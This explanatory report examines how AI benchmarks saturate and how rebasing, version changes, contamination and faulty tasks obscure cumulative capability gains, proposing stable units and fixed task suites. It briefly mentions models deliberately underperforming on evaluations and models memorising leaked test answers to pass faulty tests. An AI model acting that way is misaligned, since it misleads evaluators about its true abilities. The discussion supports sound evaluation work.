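# Measuring AI Progress When Benchmarks Saturate: Stable Units, Fixed Baselines and Alarms for Cumulative Change

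## How benchmarks saturate and why replacing them hides the total change

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers. Its developer sets these numbers by training, which means adjusting them little by little using a large body of data, rather than writing rules by hand. Language models, which draw the most attention today, take in text and often images, and produce text, including computer code. Companies release them in numbered generations, as with OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models.

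Nobody can tell how capable an AI model is by looking at the numbers inside it, so developers and outside testers give it tests. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The model may have to answer multiple-choice exam questions, do programming tasks that a computer checks, or write business documents that a judge grades. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model gets right.

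Models released five years apart are hard to compare on one benchmark, because a test that suited the older model is usually far too easy for the newer one. Testers therefore introduce harder tests as models improve, and scores start low again on each new test. Someone who follows the results sees scores rise on one test after another, but can't tell how much models have improved in total.

### The S-shaped curve

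As models become more capable, their scores on a benchmark rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, because most of its tasks lie within a limited band of difficulty. A model well below that band solves almost none of them. Within the band, each small improvement lets a model solve many more tasks. Above it, only a few tasks remain unsolved, so further improvement adds almost nothing to the score.

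The usual formula for this shape is the logistic curve. Let C be a model's capability and D a test's difficulty, both on the same scale. The share of tasks solved is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where e is about 2.718 and a is the slope, which sets how sharply the score responds to capability. (Treating capability as one number is a simplification, since real models are better at some things than others.) With a slope of 0.2, a model 20 points below the test's difficulty scores 2%, and a model 10 points below scores 12%. One exactly level with the test scores 50%. Ten points above gives 88%, and 20 above gives 98%. So four equal steps in capability add 10, 38, 38 and 10 percentage points to the score, and a fifth adds less than two.

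*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from the research group Epoch AI, points out that a test can tell models apart only in the middle of its range, because bad and extremely bad models both score 0%, and good and extremely good models both score 100%. On the logistic curve with slope a, the score rises from 12% to 88% over 4/a points of capability, which is 20 points when a is 0.2. Halving the slope would double this range, but each point of capability would then move the score only half as much, making close rivals harder to separate. Testers who want to rank this month's releases therefore have a reason to prefer steep tests, which saturate sooner.

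Real tests rarely run from 0% to 100%. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows nothing still gets about 25% by guessing, and that is the test's floor. The ceiling sits below 100% wherever some questions are faulty, because a model that answers such a question correctly will disagree with the answer key. Both can go into the formula:

score = floor + (ceiling − floor) × p

### The life of MMLU

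The best-known case is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a 2020 test with questions on history, genetics, astronomy, international law and many other subjects. Lee (2026) traces its history in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. GPT-2, already an old model when the test came out, scored 32.4%, not far above what guessing would get. GPT-3, the best language model at the time, scored 43.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023, followed by GPT-4o with 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 with 90.2% in 2025.

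About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a model can't honestly score much above 93%. Since 2024, every frontier model has scored between 88% and 93%, and Lee notes that differences this small could be random noise. MMLU is saturated, meaning that the best models score so close to its ceiling that it no longer distinguishes between them. AI companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores.

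The slowdown in scores after GPT-4 does not show that AI progress slowed. With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 93%, the formula above converts the 1.5-point gain from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 into an advance that would have added nearly eight points in the middle of the curve. But this conversion is unreliable because it is sensitive to the assumed ceiling. With a ceiling of 95%, the same gain converts to about five points. Close to the top, the result depends on exactly how many questions are broken and on a little luck in the answering, so arithmetic alone cannot correct a saturated test.

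MMLU's lead author, Dan Hendrycks, co-authored a much harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, in early 2025. The best model at its release scored 13.4%. The headline figures showed the best AI scoring about 90% on one broad knowledge test and 13% on another within the same year. Lee points out that the second test is clearly harder but that nobody can easily say by how much, and without that number the two scores cannot be plotted on one graph.

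According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), frontier models gained 30 percentage points on the new test in a single year, and evaluations meant to be hard for years now saturate in months. Lee reports that by April 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 led with 44.7%. On 1 September 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis measured 59.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

### Replacing, extending and rescaling

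Rebasing means replacing, extending or rescaling a measure so that current models fall within its useful range again. Each of these operations damages the record in a different way.

Replacement means swapping old tasks for new ones, as in the move from MMLU to Humanity's Last Exam. The two tests share no questions, so their scores can be linked only through models that have been run on both. If testers never run the older models on the new test, and companies stop running the newer models on the old one, there may be few such models or none.

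Extending a benchmark means keeping the old tasks and adding harder ones. Suppose a model solves 80 tasks out of 100, and the tester adds 50 more. The model solves five of them, so it has now solved 85 tasks, but its score has dropped from 80% to 57%. Results remain comparable with earlier ones only if the tester keeps publishing the score for the original 100 tasks separately. The evaluation group METR has built successive task suites that rate models by how long the tasks take humans. It now needs longer tasks because models solve some of its hardest ones.

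Rescaling changes a model's score without changing the tasks or the model's answers. It is common with Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns wins and losses in head-to-head comparisons into points. Only the differences between Elo ratings are meaningful, so someone has to fix one competitor's rating at a chosen value. Artificial Analysis set the rating of human experts at 1,000 in June 2026 for GDPval-AA, a benchmark of office work. In September it instead fixed the rating of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model, at 1,600.

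A conversion formula can have the same effect. For AA-Briefcase, a test built from multi-week business projects, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from a model's Elo rating, divides by 2,000, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A rating of 1,700 becomes 0.60. If the company subtracted 1,000 instead, the same rating would become 0.35, and the model's overall index score, in which this test has a 15% weight, would fall by almost four points even though its work was the same. The company says it may update these parameters as models progress. Rescaling is the easiest of the three to undo if the tester publishes both the old and new formulas.

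### The versions of one index

All of this has happened to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks and one of the most widely quoted single measures of model quality. Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself and publishes a version history, so the effect of each change is unusually easy to follow. The company released version 1.0 in January 2024 and has released nine numbered versions in 2026 alone, from 4.0 in January to 5.0.1, which has been current since November.

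Version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index dropped three tests: MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to MMLU), the programming test LiveCodeBench and the mathematics competition AIME 2025. The best models had largely mastered all three, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* reported that the top score on the index fell from 73 to 50.

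Version 4.1 of the index followed in June. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench, a test of following instructions, because it no longer distinguished frontier models, and gave more weight to longer, more independent work. Claude Fable 5 had entered the index days earlier with 64.9 points, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. It scored 60 on the new version.

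The steepest fall of the year in the scores of a named set of models came in September. On 1 September, Claude Fable 5.1 had a score of 66, the highest Artificial Analysis had measured up to then. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis released version 4.2, which dropped the science test GPQA Diamond as saturated and added two harder tests. It released version 4.3 later that month, and Claude Fable 5.1's score was then 53.

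| Change of version | What the figure refers to | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 to 4.0 (January 2026) | Top score on the index | 73 | 50 |
| 4.0 to 4.1 (June 2026) | Claude Fable 5 | 64.9 | 60 |
| 4.1.1 to 4.3 (September 2026) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 |
| 4.1.1 to 4.3 (September 2026) | Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 |
| 4.1.1 to 4.3 (September 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 |
| 4.3 to 5.0 or later (autumn 2026) | GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 |

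Part of the September fall came from a new edition of Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. Terminal-Bench had a 10% weight in both version 4.2 and version 4.3. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 91.4% on the old edition and 52.0% on the new one, and that 39.4-point difference, times 0.10, took 3.9 points off its total.

The index's ranking held up well through the September version change. The three Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol kept the same order, and Claude Fable 5.1's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol changed only from five points to six. The index is mainly used by buyers choosing between current models, and the new version is better for that than the old. But the scores are misleading when read as a history, because the version change did not shift them all in the same direction. GPT-6 Astra had 53 points on version 4.3, and its Artificial Analysis page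 gave it 57 after the move to version 5. No single correction, such as adding 13 points to every score after September, would therefore repair the series.

A newsletter writer at datamager ran into this problem in 2026 while trying to find out how much the best model had improved since January 2025. The top score was 69 in August 2025, when GPT-5 was new, but 61 by the time of GPT-5.6, so AI had got worse if judged by the published scores. A company slide from November 2026, which Simon Willison described on his weblog, also gives Google's Gemini 4 Neon a score of 61. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same score on 1 September, before the new tests lowered it to 47.

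The same writer estimated when the best models would reach an expected score of 90% on each component of the index, and treated that as the end of the component's usefulness. By this estimate, GPQA had already reached that point and Terminal-Bench 2.1 would reach it around October, both close to what happened. SciCode, a test of scientific programming, and τ³-Banking, a customer-service test, were expected to last past 2028. But Artificial Analysis retired τ³-Banking in September 2026 and SciCode in October, although the best score on SciCode had been only 62% about a month earlier. Saturation was only one reason for the changes. The company also wanted tasks closer to real work, and more tests whose questions or answers it keeps private so that developers cannot tune their models to them. Even a test that is far from saturated may not stay in use long enough to measure long-term progress.

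How much a new version of a benchmark hides depends largely on whether the tester rescores the old models. Artificial Analysis has done so for small revisions of its index. Version 4.1.1, in August 2026, mostly changed the AI models that grade the answers, and Artificial Analysis applied it to every published result; the largest increase was 2.7 points, for Muse Spark 1.2. Version 5.0, by contrast, left many models without a new score. Raschka's gallery of model designs (*AA Intelligence Index*, 2026) copies each model's score from the company's site. On 2 November, 87 models in the gallery had a page on that site, but only 15 of those had a version 5.0 total. Globaia, a site that charts AI progress from 2023 onwards, had to stop using the index because version 5 covered only the newest models. It switched to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which links many benchmarks on one scale.

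Artificial Analysis has reached much the same conclusion about its own Intelligence Index. It now publishes a second scale, the Progress Index, which it says is meant for comparing models released years apart. On the company's AI trends page, charts of capability over time use the Progress Index, while the Intelligence Index is kept for comparing the current leading models.

### Six years and three tests

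An invented example shows the size of the loss. Suppose that frontier capability rises by ten points a year for six years, from 100 to 160. Testers use three tests in turn, with difficulties of 110, 130 and 150. Each test has a slope of 0.2, no guessing floor and no faulty questions. At the start, the best model is ten points below the first test's difficulty, so it scores 12%. Two years later, the best model is ten points above it and scores 88%. The testers judge that the first test is nearly saturated and introduce the second, where the same model scores 12% on the same day.

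| Year | True capability | Test 1 (difficulty 110) | Test 2 (difficulty 130) | Test 3 (difficulty 150) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | **12%** | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 120 | **88%** | **12%** | 0.2% |
| 4 | 140 | 99.8% | **88%** | **12%** |
| 6 | 160 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | **88%** |

The public sees only the figures in bold. On each of three successive tests, the score climbs from 12% to 88% in two years, which represents a gain of 20 points in capability. Capability rises by 60 points in total, but no single test shows more than 20. Someone who looks only at the best published score at the end of years two, four and six sees 88% each time and might conclude that nothing had changed.

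We can also express the same gap in odds. On a logistic curve, each 20-point rise multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by e^4, or about 55, so three such rises multiply them by roughly 160,000. The last model usually solves a typical task from the third test, on which the first model had one chance in 22,000 of success.

The full 60 points can be recovered in this example only because the same model took both tests on the day of each change and the difficulties of the tests are known on a common scale. Without the overlapping results, the three gains could not be added together, since the second test might be five, 20 or 50 points harder than the first. This is why it matters that 72 models in Raschka's gallery had no version 5.0 score. Each missing score could have helped link the old scale to the new.

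In 1995 the biologist Daniel Pauly described this kind of forgetting in fisheries science and called it shifting baseline syndrome. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of its own career as normal and measures losses from there. The next generation starts with lower stocks and treats those as normal. Each generation records a modest decline, but no one records the disappearance of most of the fish, because it spans several careers. In AI, capability rises rather than falls, and the baseline moves much faster, every few months and by open decision. The effect on the record is still similar. Pauly's remedy was to recover old observations, even anecdotes, that could tie the present to a distant starting point. AI's starting points are recent, and many of the old models and tests still exist, so the practical question is what could be held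 fixed.

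## What a stable unit of capability would have to be

Whatever testers hold fixed, the resulting numbers will support some comparisons and not others. Psychologists met this problem long before AI. In the 1930s, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years on whether anyone can measure a sensation, such as how loud a tone seems to a listener, but its members could not agree on what measuring means. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in how far someone can change the numbers without losing the facts they record.

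### Order, differences and ratios

An ordinal scale records only order. Geologists number minerals by hardness, from talc at 1 to diamond at 10, based on which minerals scratch which others. Any other increasing numbers would show the same order, so the gap between 9 and 10 need not equal the gap between 1 and 2.

An interval scale also records the size of differences. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 20 to 30, but the zero point is set by convention. The same temperatures of 10°C and 20°C are 50°F and 68°F, so 20°C is not "twice as hot" as 10°C.

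A ratio scale has a true zero, and only its unit can change. Four hours is twice as long as two hours, whether we measure them in hours or minutes.

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, sorts AI measurements into the same types. (Stevens's list also has a nominal type, in which numbers serve only as names, as on football shirts.)

| Scale | Changes that leave it intact | Everyday example | AI example |
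|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any that keep the order | Hardness of minerals | Rank on a leaderboard |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding any constant | Degrees Celsius | A capability score from item response theory, which estimates ability and difficulty together |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Duration | Training time, energy use |

According to Stevens, a scale is not an interval scale if it serves its purpose just as well after someone squares or cubes every number on it.

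### Can benchmark scores show speed?

The essay *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* warns against doing arithmetic on charts of benchmark scores. It argues that a claim about speed, such as that AI improved faster this year than last, compares the size of gains. Gains can be compared only if a point stands for the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale, which requires at least an interval scale. On a benchmark, however, what a point stands for depends on which tasks the designer included, and the S-shaped curve is steepest where most of those tasks lie. There is no independent measure of capability to show which choice of tasks spaces the points evenly. Benchmark scores can therefore rank models, but they can't show how fast AI is improving or whether progress is accelerating without an added assumption about the spacing.

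The essay's example is FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A jump of 20 percentage points means that a model has solved 60 more of them. The jump would be the same whether the model had become much better at mathematics in general or had picked up one skill that let it solve 60 similar problems.

A percentage score has a true zero, so a model that scores 40% on a benchmark has solved twice as many tasks as one that scores 20%. This does not necessarily mean that it is twice as capable. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, criticise the habit of treating Stevens's types as fixed labels for data. The habit is risky with test scores because the same scores can be a ratio scale for the number of tasks solved but only an ordinal scale for capability.

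Even ranking models requires assuming that they have a single ordering from worse to better. If one model solves 40% of FrontierMath's easier problems and 20% of its hardest, while another solves 60% and 5%, neither is clearly better at mathematics. Perrier notes that when models trade places in this way, a single ordering may not exist.

The argument is sound but easy to overstate. Some comparisons of gains hold on every plausible spacing of the scale. For example, no plausible spacing would make the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 smaller than the step from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1. An alarm for total change can also work on a purely ordinal scale if it goes off at a fixed level. Stretching the scale moves the model's score and the threshold together, so the alarm still goes off on the same day. An alarm for faster change compares gains, so stretching the scale can change when it goes off.

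### One, two, four and eight hours

A hypothetical series shows how much the spacing matters. Suppose the best model can initially complete tasks that take a human expert an hour, and that the length of the tasks it can complete doubles every year.

| Year | Task length | Gain in hours | Doublings so far | Gain in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | | 0 | |
| 1 | 2 hours | 1 | 1 | 1 |
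| 2 | 4 hours | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 hours | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Progress accelerates when measured in hours but is steady when measured in doublings, which are logarithms to base 2. If we add one to the number of doublings and take the logarithm again, progress slows, with yearly gains of 1, 0.58 and 0.42. All three scales rank the models in the same order, so if the data are only ordinal, there is no reason to prefer one scale over another.

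The usual reply is that hours are not only ordinal. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* objects less to what it calls natural metrics, such as the length of task a model can do, how much faster people work with AI, or the profit an AI agent makes. Hours, dollars and units of computing are all defined independently of the test. With such a unit, the table shows two compatible facts, that the gain in hours doubles each year and that the yearly growth factor stays the same.

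This gives the differences a meaning, but it leaves open which of them should count as acceleration. If the result for year 4 is above 16 hours, progress has sped up in both hours and doublings, and if it is below 12 hours, progress has slowed in both. Between those values, the two scales give opposite answers. At 14 hours, for example, the gain in hours is the largest yet (six), while the gain in doublings is the smallest yet (0.81). Anyone who wants a rate alarm therefore has to choose the scale before the results come in, or people will argue for whichever one gives the answer they like.

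Another problem with the reply is that these units measure capability only indirectly. Computing power measures what a developer puts into a model, and two developers can get different results from the same amount. An agent's profits can fall because rival agents have entered its market, even though the agent itself hasn't changed. The hours a task takes depend on who does it, since an expert may need one hour and a novice ten. Such units measure time, money or computing exactly, but they are evidence about capability only to the extent that someone has checked how the two are related.

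### Price indices and chain drift

Economists have long had to measure change over decades, even as the things they measure change. A price index tracks the cost of a basket of goods, but a basket from 1990 has no smartphones in it. The usual solution is chain-linking, in which statisticians measure price change with the old basket up to a link month and with the new basket from then on, and multiply the results.

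The UK's statistics office, the ONS, introduces a new basket every January. In its example of the arithmetic, prices rise by 10% from January to December 2024 and by 2% from December to January 2025, so the chained index goes from 100 to 110 × 1.02 = 112.2.

Chain-linking preserves the rate of change between neighbouring periods, measured on goods that people buy, but gives up the direct comparison between the first basket and the last. A chained index and a direct comparison can give different results, and economists call the difference chain drift. *Chain drift in the Chained Consumer Price Index*, an article from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, gives a simple example in which two goods alternate between $1 and $2, so that each month one price doubles and the other halves. A crude index that averages the two price ratios gives (2 + ½) / 2 = 1.25, or 25% inflation, every month. After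 twelve months both prices are back where they began, but the chained index is about 14.5 times as high.

Better formulas avoid most of this. The Bureau's article estimates that drift added 0.11% a year to its chained index, or 2.1% over the 18 years to December 2017, while prices rose by about 40%. One of its checks adds an artificial last month with the same prices and quantities as the first. A chain without drift should then return to its starting value.

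AI testers can rarely check a chain of linked tests from end to end. A statistician can look up the price of bread in both 1999 and 2017, but a model from 2020 scores near zero on today's hardest tests, so errors in the links go unnoticed and add up. If each link is off by about two points in a random direction, the total error over ten links will typically be about six points (2 × √10). If the errors are all in the same direction, the total will be about 20.

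Linking on shared items has another weakness, which matters especially when quality improves through new products. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found that an index following each AI model's own price from month to month fell by only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu's main index, which compares prices at equal capability, fell by about 40% a year, though with a wide margin of error (10% to 59%). Existing models hardly changed in price. New models entered the market at prices close to those of the models they surpassed, and an index of continuing products misses that gain in quality.

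### Equating exams

Exam boards need scores from different years to mean the same thing, but they cannot reuse a paper that candidates have already seen. One solution is common-item equating, in which the papers from two different years share a small set of identical questions, called anchors.

Suppose candidates average 30 marks out of 50 in both years, but answer six of ten anchor questions correctly in the first year and seven in the second. Suppose also that in the first year, candidates scored four more marks on the whole paper for each extra anchor question they answered correctly. The second group would then have averaged about 34 on the first paper, so the second paper was harder, and 30 marks on it are worth about 34 on the first.

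Equating preserves the meaning of a score while the questions change. It relies on anchor questions, which appear in both versions of a test and must be equally hard for people of equal ability in either group. If the anchor questions leak before the second group takes its test, that group looks stronger than it is, so its test looks harder than it is, and everyone in the group gets a higher converted score.

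Two versions of a capability scale can rank models almost identically and still give very different estimates of how quickly things are changing. Zhu placed 782 models on one scale using 4,605 scores, with ten benchmarks as anchors between older and newer models. Of the nine anchors that Zhu could check, six behaved differently for models released in different years, a pattern consistent with test questions having leaked into training data. Removing those six left the ranking almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998. But when Zhu took the capability estimates at face value, the estimated yearly fall in price at equal capability shrank from about 59% to 32%. Under the more cautious method that Zhu had chosen in advance, the shift was smaller and could have been due to chance.

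### The SAT and the long-term NAEP

The SAT, an American college entrance exam, is an example of an open change of scale. The College Board, its owner, set the average score at 500 for the students who took it in 1941. It equated later tests to that scale for half a century, while a much larger and more varied group of students began taking the exam. By the early 1990s the average was about 425 in verbal and 475 in mathematics, so a score of 500 no longer meant average.

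In 1995 the Board recentered the scale, using students who finished school in 1990 as the new reference group, and published tables for converting old scores. An old verbal score of 500 became 580, 600 became 670 and 700 became 760. Colleges could still compare applicants from before and after the change, but the conversion changed the gaps between scores unevenly. The 100-point gaps between these old scores became 90-point gaps, and old verbal scores from about 730 upwards all became 800, so the differences among them can't be recovered from the new scores.

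The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American schoolchildren. Its long-term trend assessment has followed reading since 1971 and mathematics since 1973, changing the questions and procedures as little as possible. The reason for this caution became clear in 1986, when reading scores had fallen further in two years than seemed plausible. NAEP's researchers later gave the old and new versions of the test to comparable groups of students and traced much of the drop to changes in how the test presented its questions, including their order and timing.

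When NAEP modernised the long-term assessment in 2004, it ran a bridge study in which randomly chosen groups of students took either the old version or the new one in the same year. Because the groups were random, any sizeable difference between their results had to come from the test. This preserved the trend across the change, but it required a double round of testing. A test built for continuity also gradually loses touch with what schools teach, so NAEP runs a separate main assessment with more current content. Rescoring older models at every change of version would preserve a benchmark's trend in the same way, and models are easier to retest than students.

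### Six tests for a unit

These cases suggest six tests for any proposed unit of AI capability.

1. The reference does not move. Testers must be able to return to the same task, person, model or physical quantity years later. If they do have to replace it, they should measure the old and new references side by side and publish the conversion, as the College Board and NAEP did.

2. There is room above the best system. Otherwise the unit saturates, as the recentered SAT did for its strongest verbal candidates.

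3. A step means the same thing along the whole range. No unit may pass this test perfectly. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluation, argues that using any benchmark already commits the evaluator to assumptions about which differences matter and which are noise. The least a publisher can do is state the assumption about spacing and check whether the main result survives a different one.

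4. The unit applies to old and new systems alike. This requires working copies of old models, or tasks on which both old and new models get informative scores. It also requires fair elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and computing budget that testers use to get a model's best performance. Otherwise a better set of tools can pass for a better model.

5. Developers cannot easily game it. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, lists two common problems: models that have seen the test questions in training, and companies that report only their favourable results. Anchors need the most protection, since an error in one spreads to everything linked through it. In Zhu's data, however, developers had reported 40% of the anchor scores themselves, against 19% of the others.

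6. The public can grasp what it means. Celsius works partly because everyone knows freezing and boiling water, as *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out. For AI, the obvious equivalent is human performance. But the same paper raises the objection that difficulty may work so differently for people and for AI that no common scale fits both. The units that are easiest to explain may therefore be the ones that have most trouble with the third test.

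## Fixed and held-out task suites

The most direct approach is to hold the test itself fixed. A fixed task suite is a benchmark whose owner commits not to replace, extend or rescale it, so every new model is tested on the same tasks as earlier models. The total change is then the newest model's score minus the first model's, provided nothing else about the test has changed and scores still have room to rise.

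### What has to stay the same

Many benchmarks now use the model as an agent, which works through a task in many steps, for example by running commands on a computer and reading the results. An agent's score depends on its surroundings as well as on the model, so a tester has to freeze four things:

- The items, including the software they run on. In the coding test SWE-bench, some correct answers could fail merely because the tester used Windows instead of Linux, or a different version of the Python language, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).
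- The scoring, including how many attempts count. A model that solves a task once in ten attempts gets full marks if any success counts, and 10% if the tester takes the average.
- The tools. The harness is the program that passes a model's commands to the computer, returns the results, and decides how much of its earlier work the model can still see.
- The budget of time and tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write).

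The token budget can affect a score as much as the model does. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, uses a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. In the institute's paper on this network, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens. With 100 million tokens, the same model averaged 16 steps, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. If a chart compared old models run on the small budget with new models run on the large one, part of the progress it showed would come from the larger budget.

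A fixed token limit makes models comparable. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes a trend that the institute estimated with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. But results under that limit provide little evidence of what an attacker could do with forty times as many.

### Old and new harnesses

The harness causes a more severe version of the same problem. A harness from 2024 might show the model only short extracts of a file, because models then could not read much text at once, and stop it after 30 commands. A newer model that could read the whole file and work for hours would look weaker than it is. If the tester writes a better harness, the new model's score goes up, but nobody knows how much the old model would also have gained from it.

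The remedy is to run both models under both harnesses. The figures here are invented.

| | 2024 harness | 2026 harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 36% |
| New model | 50% | 70% |

The old model scores 30% under the old harness and 36% under the new one, while the new model scores 50% and 70%. Comparing each model's score at its release shows a rise of 40 points. The new model is 20 points better than the old one under the old harness and 34 points better under the new one, and switching to the new harness adds six points for the old model and 20 for the new. No single way of dividing the 40 points between model and harness is correct, because part of the gain comes from the new model's ability to use tools that the old one could not. Testers should therefore publish all four scores. If the old model cannot run in the new harness, the two models can be compared only under the old harness,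 which probably understates the change.

Low scores need the same care. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide from an association of AI companies, recommends prompting models consistently and checking whether a model failed because it refused the task or deliberately underperformed. The AI Security Institute switches off safeguards against hacking for some of its tests because a refusal would give no evidence about the model's ability.

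### Leaked questions

Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. Fixed suites are especially exposed because the longer a public test stays unchanged, the more time there is for it to leak.

In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI measured the effect with a test called GSM1k. They based it on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level arithmetic word problems that had been public since 2021. Zhang's team had people write about 1,200 new problems without help from language models, matched them to the old ones in difficulty, and kept them private. A model should score about the same on both sets if it had learned arithmetic, but worse on the new set if it had memorised answers.

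Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems. Models that could more easily reproduce GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, which suggests that memorisation was part of the cause. The best models of the time showed little or no drop. School arithmetic no longer tests frontier models, but evaluators can still check for memorisation by writing a matched set of problems that no model has seen and comparing scores on the two sets.

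Testers usually protect tasks by holding them out, which means keeping them from developers and out of training data. Outsiders then can't check the questions for mistakes. A tester who reaches a model over the internet also sends the questions to the developer's servers, so held-out tasks stay secret only if the developer agrees not to keep them or lets the tester run the model elsewhere.

### Two coding tests that OpenAI gave up

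SWE-bench Verified is a public suite of 500 problems, each taken from a real bug report in an open-source Python project. The model receives the report and the code and writes a fix, which hidden automatic tests then check. OpenAI released the suite in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench to remove unfair ones. Scores on it became a standard part of model announcements.

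In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting the score. The best result had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details, such as a particular function name, that were not in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention.

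These figures imply about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the set. If none of the 82 could be solved honestly, the ceiling would be near 84%, three points above the best score. The true number may be higher, since the audit did not cover the other 362 problems.

OpenAI also found contamination in all three models it probed: its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each could reproduce the original human fix or the exact problem description for some tasks. Gemini did so when given only a task's identification number. OpenAI gave examples but no figure for the share of problems that had leaked. In one example, leaked information could help a model pass a faulty test. The tests for a problem in the web framework Django required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not ask for, but GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had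 added this setting around version 4.1. Faulty tests lower scores and leaks raise them, so a rise of a few points near the ceiling could come from better programming or more memorization.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. An automated review with a final human check counted 200 broken tasks, and a separate team of engineers counted 249.

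If all those tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored much above 70%. Some must have been passable despite their faults. The engineers named weak tests, which accept incomplete fixes, as the most common issue in 9.4% of the benchmark. So the share of faulty tasks does not by itself determine the highest possible score.

A tester who has kept every model's result on every item can keep using a fixed suite after such faults are found. The tester can remove the faulty items, recalculate all the old scores, and publish both the original and corrected series. If the tester kept only the totals, the old scores can't be corrected this way, so the corrected suite starts a new series.

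### Putting off the ceiling

One way to make a suite last is to include tasks that range from very easy to far beyond any current model, but this makes scores less precise. If a suite has 100 tasks in five levels of difficulty, perhaps only 20 are informative about any one model. A score of 50% on 20 tasks has a standard error of 11 points, compared with 5 points on 100 tasks.

Models can quickly approach the top of a task suite even when its tasks vary widely in difficulty. The AI Security Institute's "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which a model must break into a system to find hidden text, range from beginner to expert level. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025, and a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time.

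Task writers may also misjudge what is hard for a machine. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing company Irregular, gives results on FrontierCyber, a hacking suite that tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware.

| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The older model did slightly better on Hard tasks than on Easy ones, and the newer model did better on Hard than on Medium. The Elite tasks leave room for growth, but the scores on them are all zero, so we can't tell how much. Their place on the scale is a guess until models solve some of them.

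Another design keeps reserve items sealed for later years. Suppose a tester writes 1,000 tasks, divides them at random into five sets of 200, and opens one set a year. The sets differ in difficulty only by chance, so scores remain comparable even if each set leaks soon after use. However, when scores are near 50%, chance alone can produce a difference of almost ten points between two sets. The tester can check for leaks by also running each new model on last year's set. A much better score on the old set suggests memorisation, as with GSM1k.

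Sealing task sets protects them against leaks but not against saturation, because five sets of equal difficulty will all saturate at the same time. To delay saturation as well, the reserve needs tasks that no present model can solve, and the people who write them have to make sure the tasks are fair without seeing any model succeed.

Unsolved research problems offer even stronger protection against leaked answers, because no answer exists yet. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems collects problems that mathematicians have failed to solve but whose solutions a computer program can check. The first solution came in March 2026, when Kevin Barreto and Liam Price used GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a problem about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. Epoch AI then found that several other models available at the time could also solve it, so the date of the first solution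 depended partly on who tried and what harness they used.

Open problems have weaknesses as a unit of capability. There are few of them, and some are open because they are very hard, others because few people have worked on them. Each problem also stops being a fair test of new models once its solution is published, since they may have been trained on it. Researchers can still fairly test older models whose training ended before the solution appeared, and so add earlier models to the record.

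### The UK's cyber ranges

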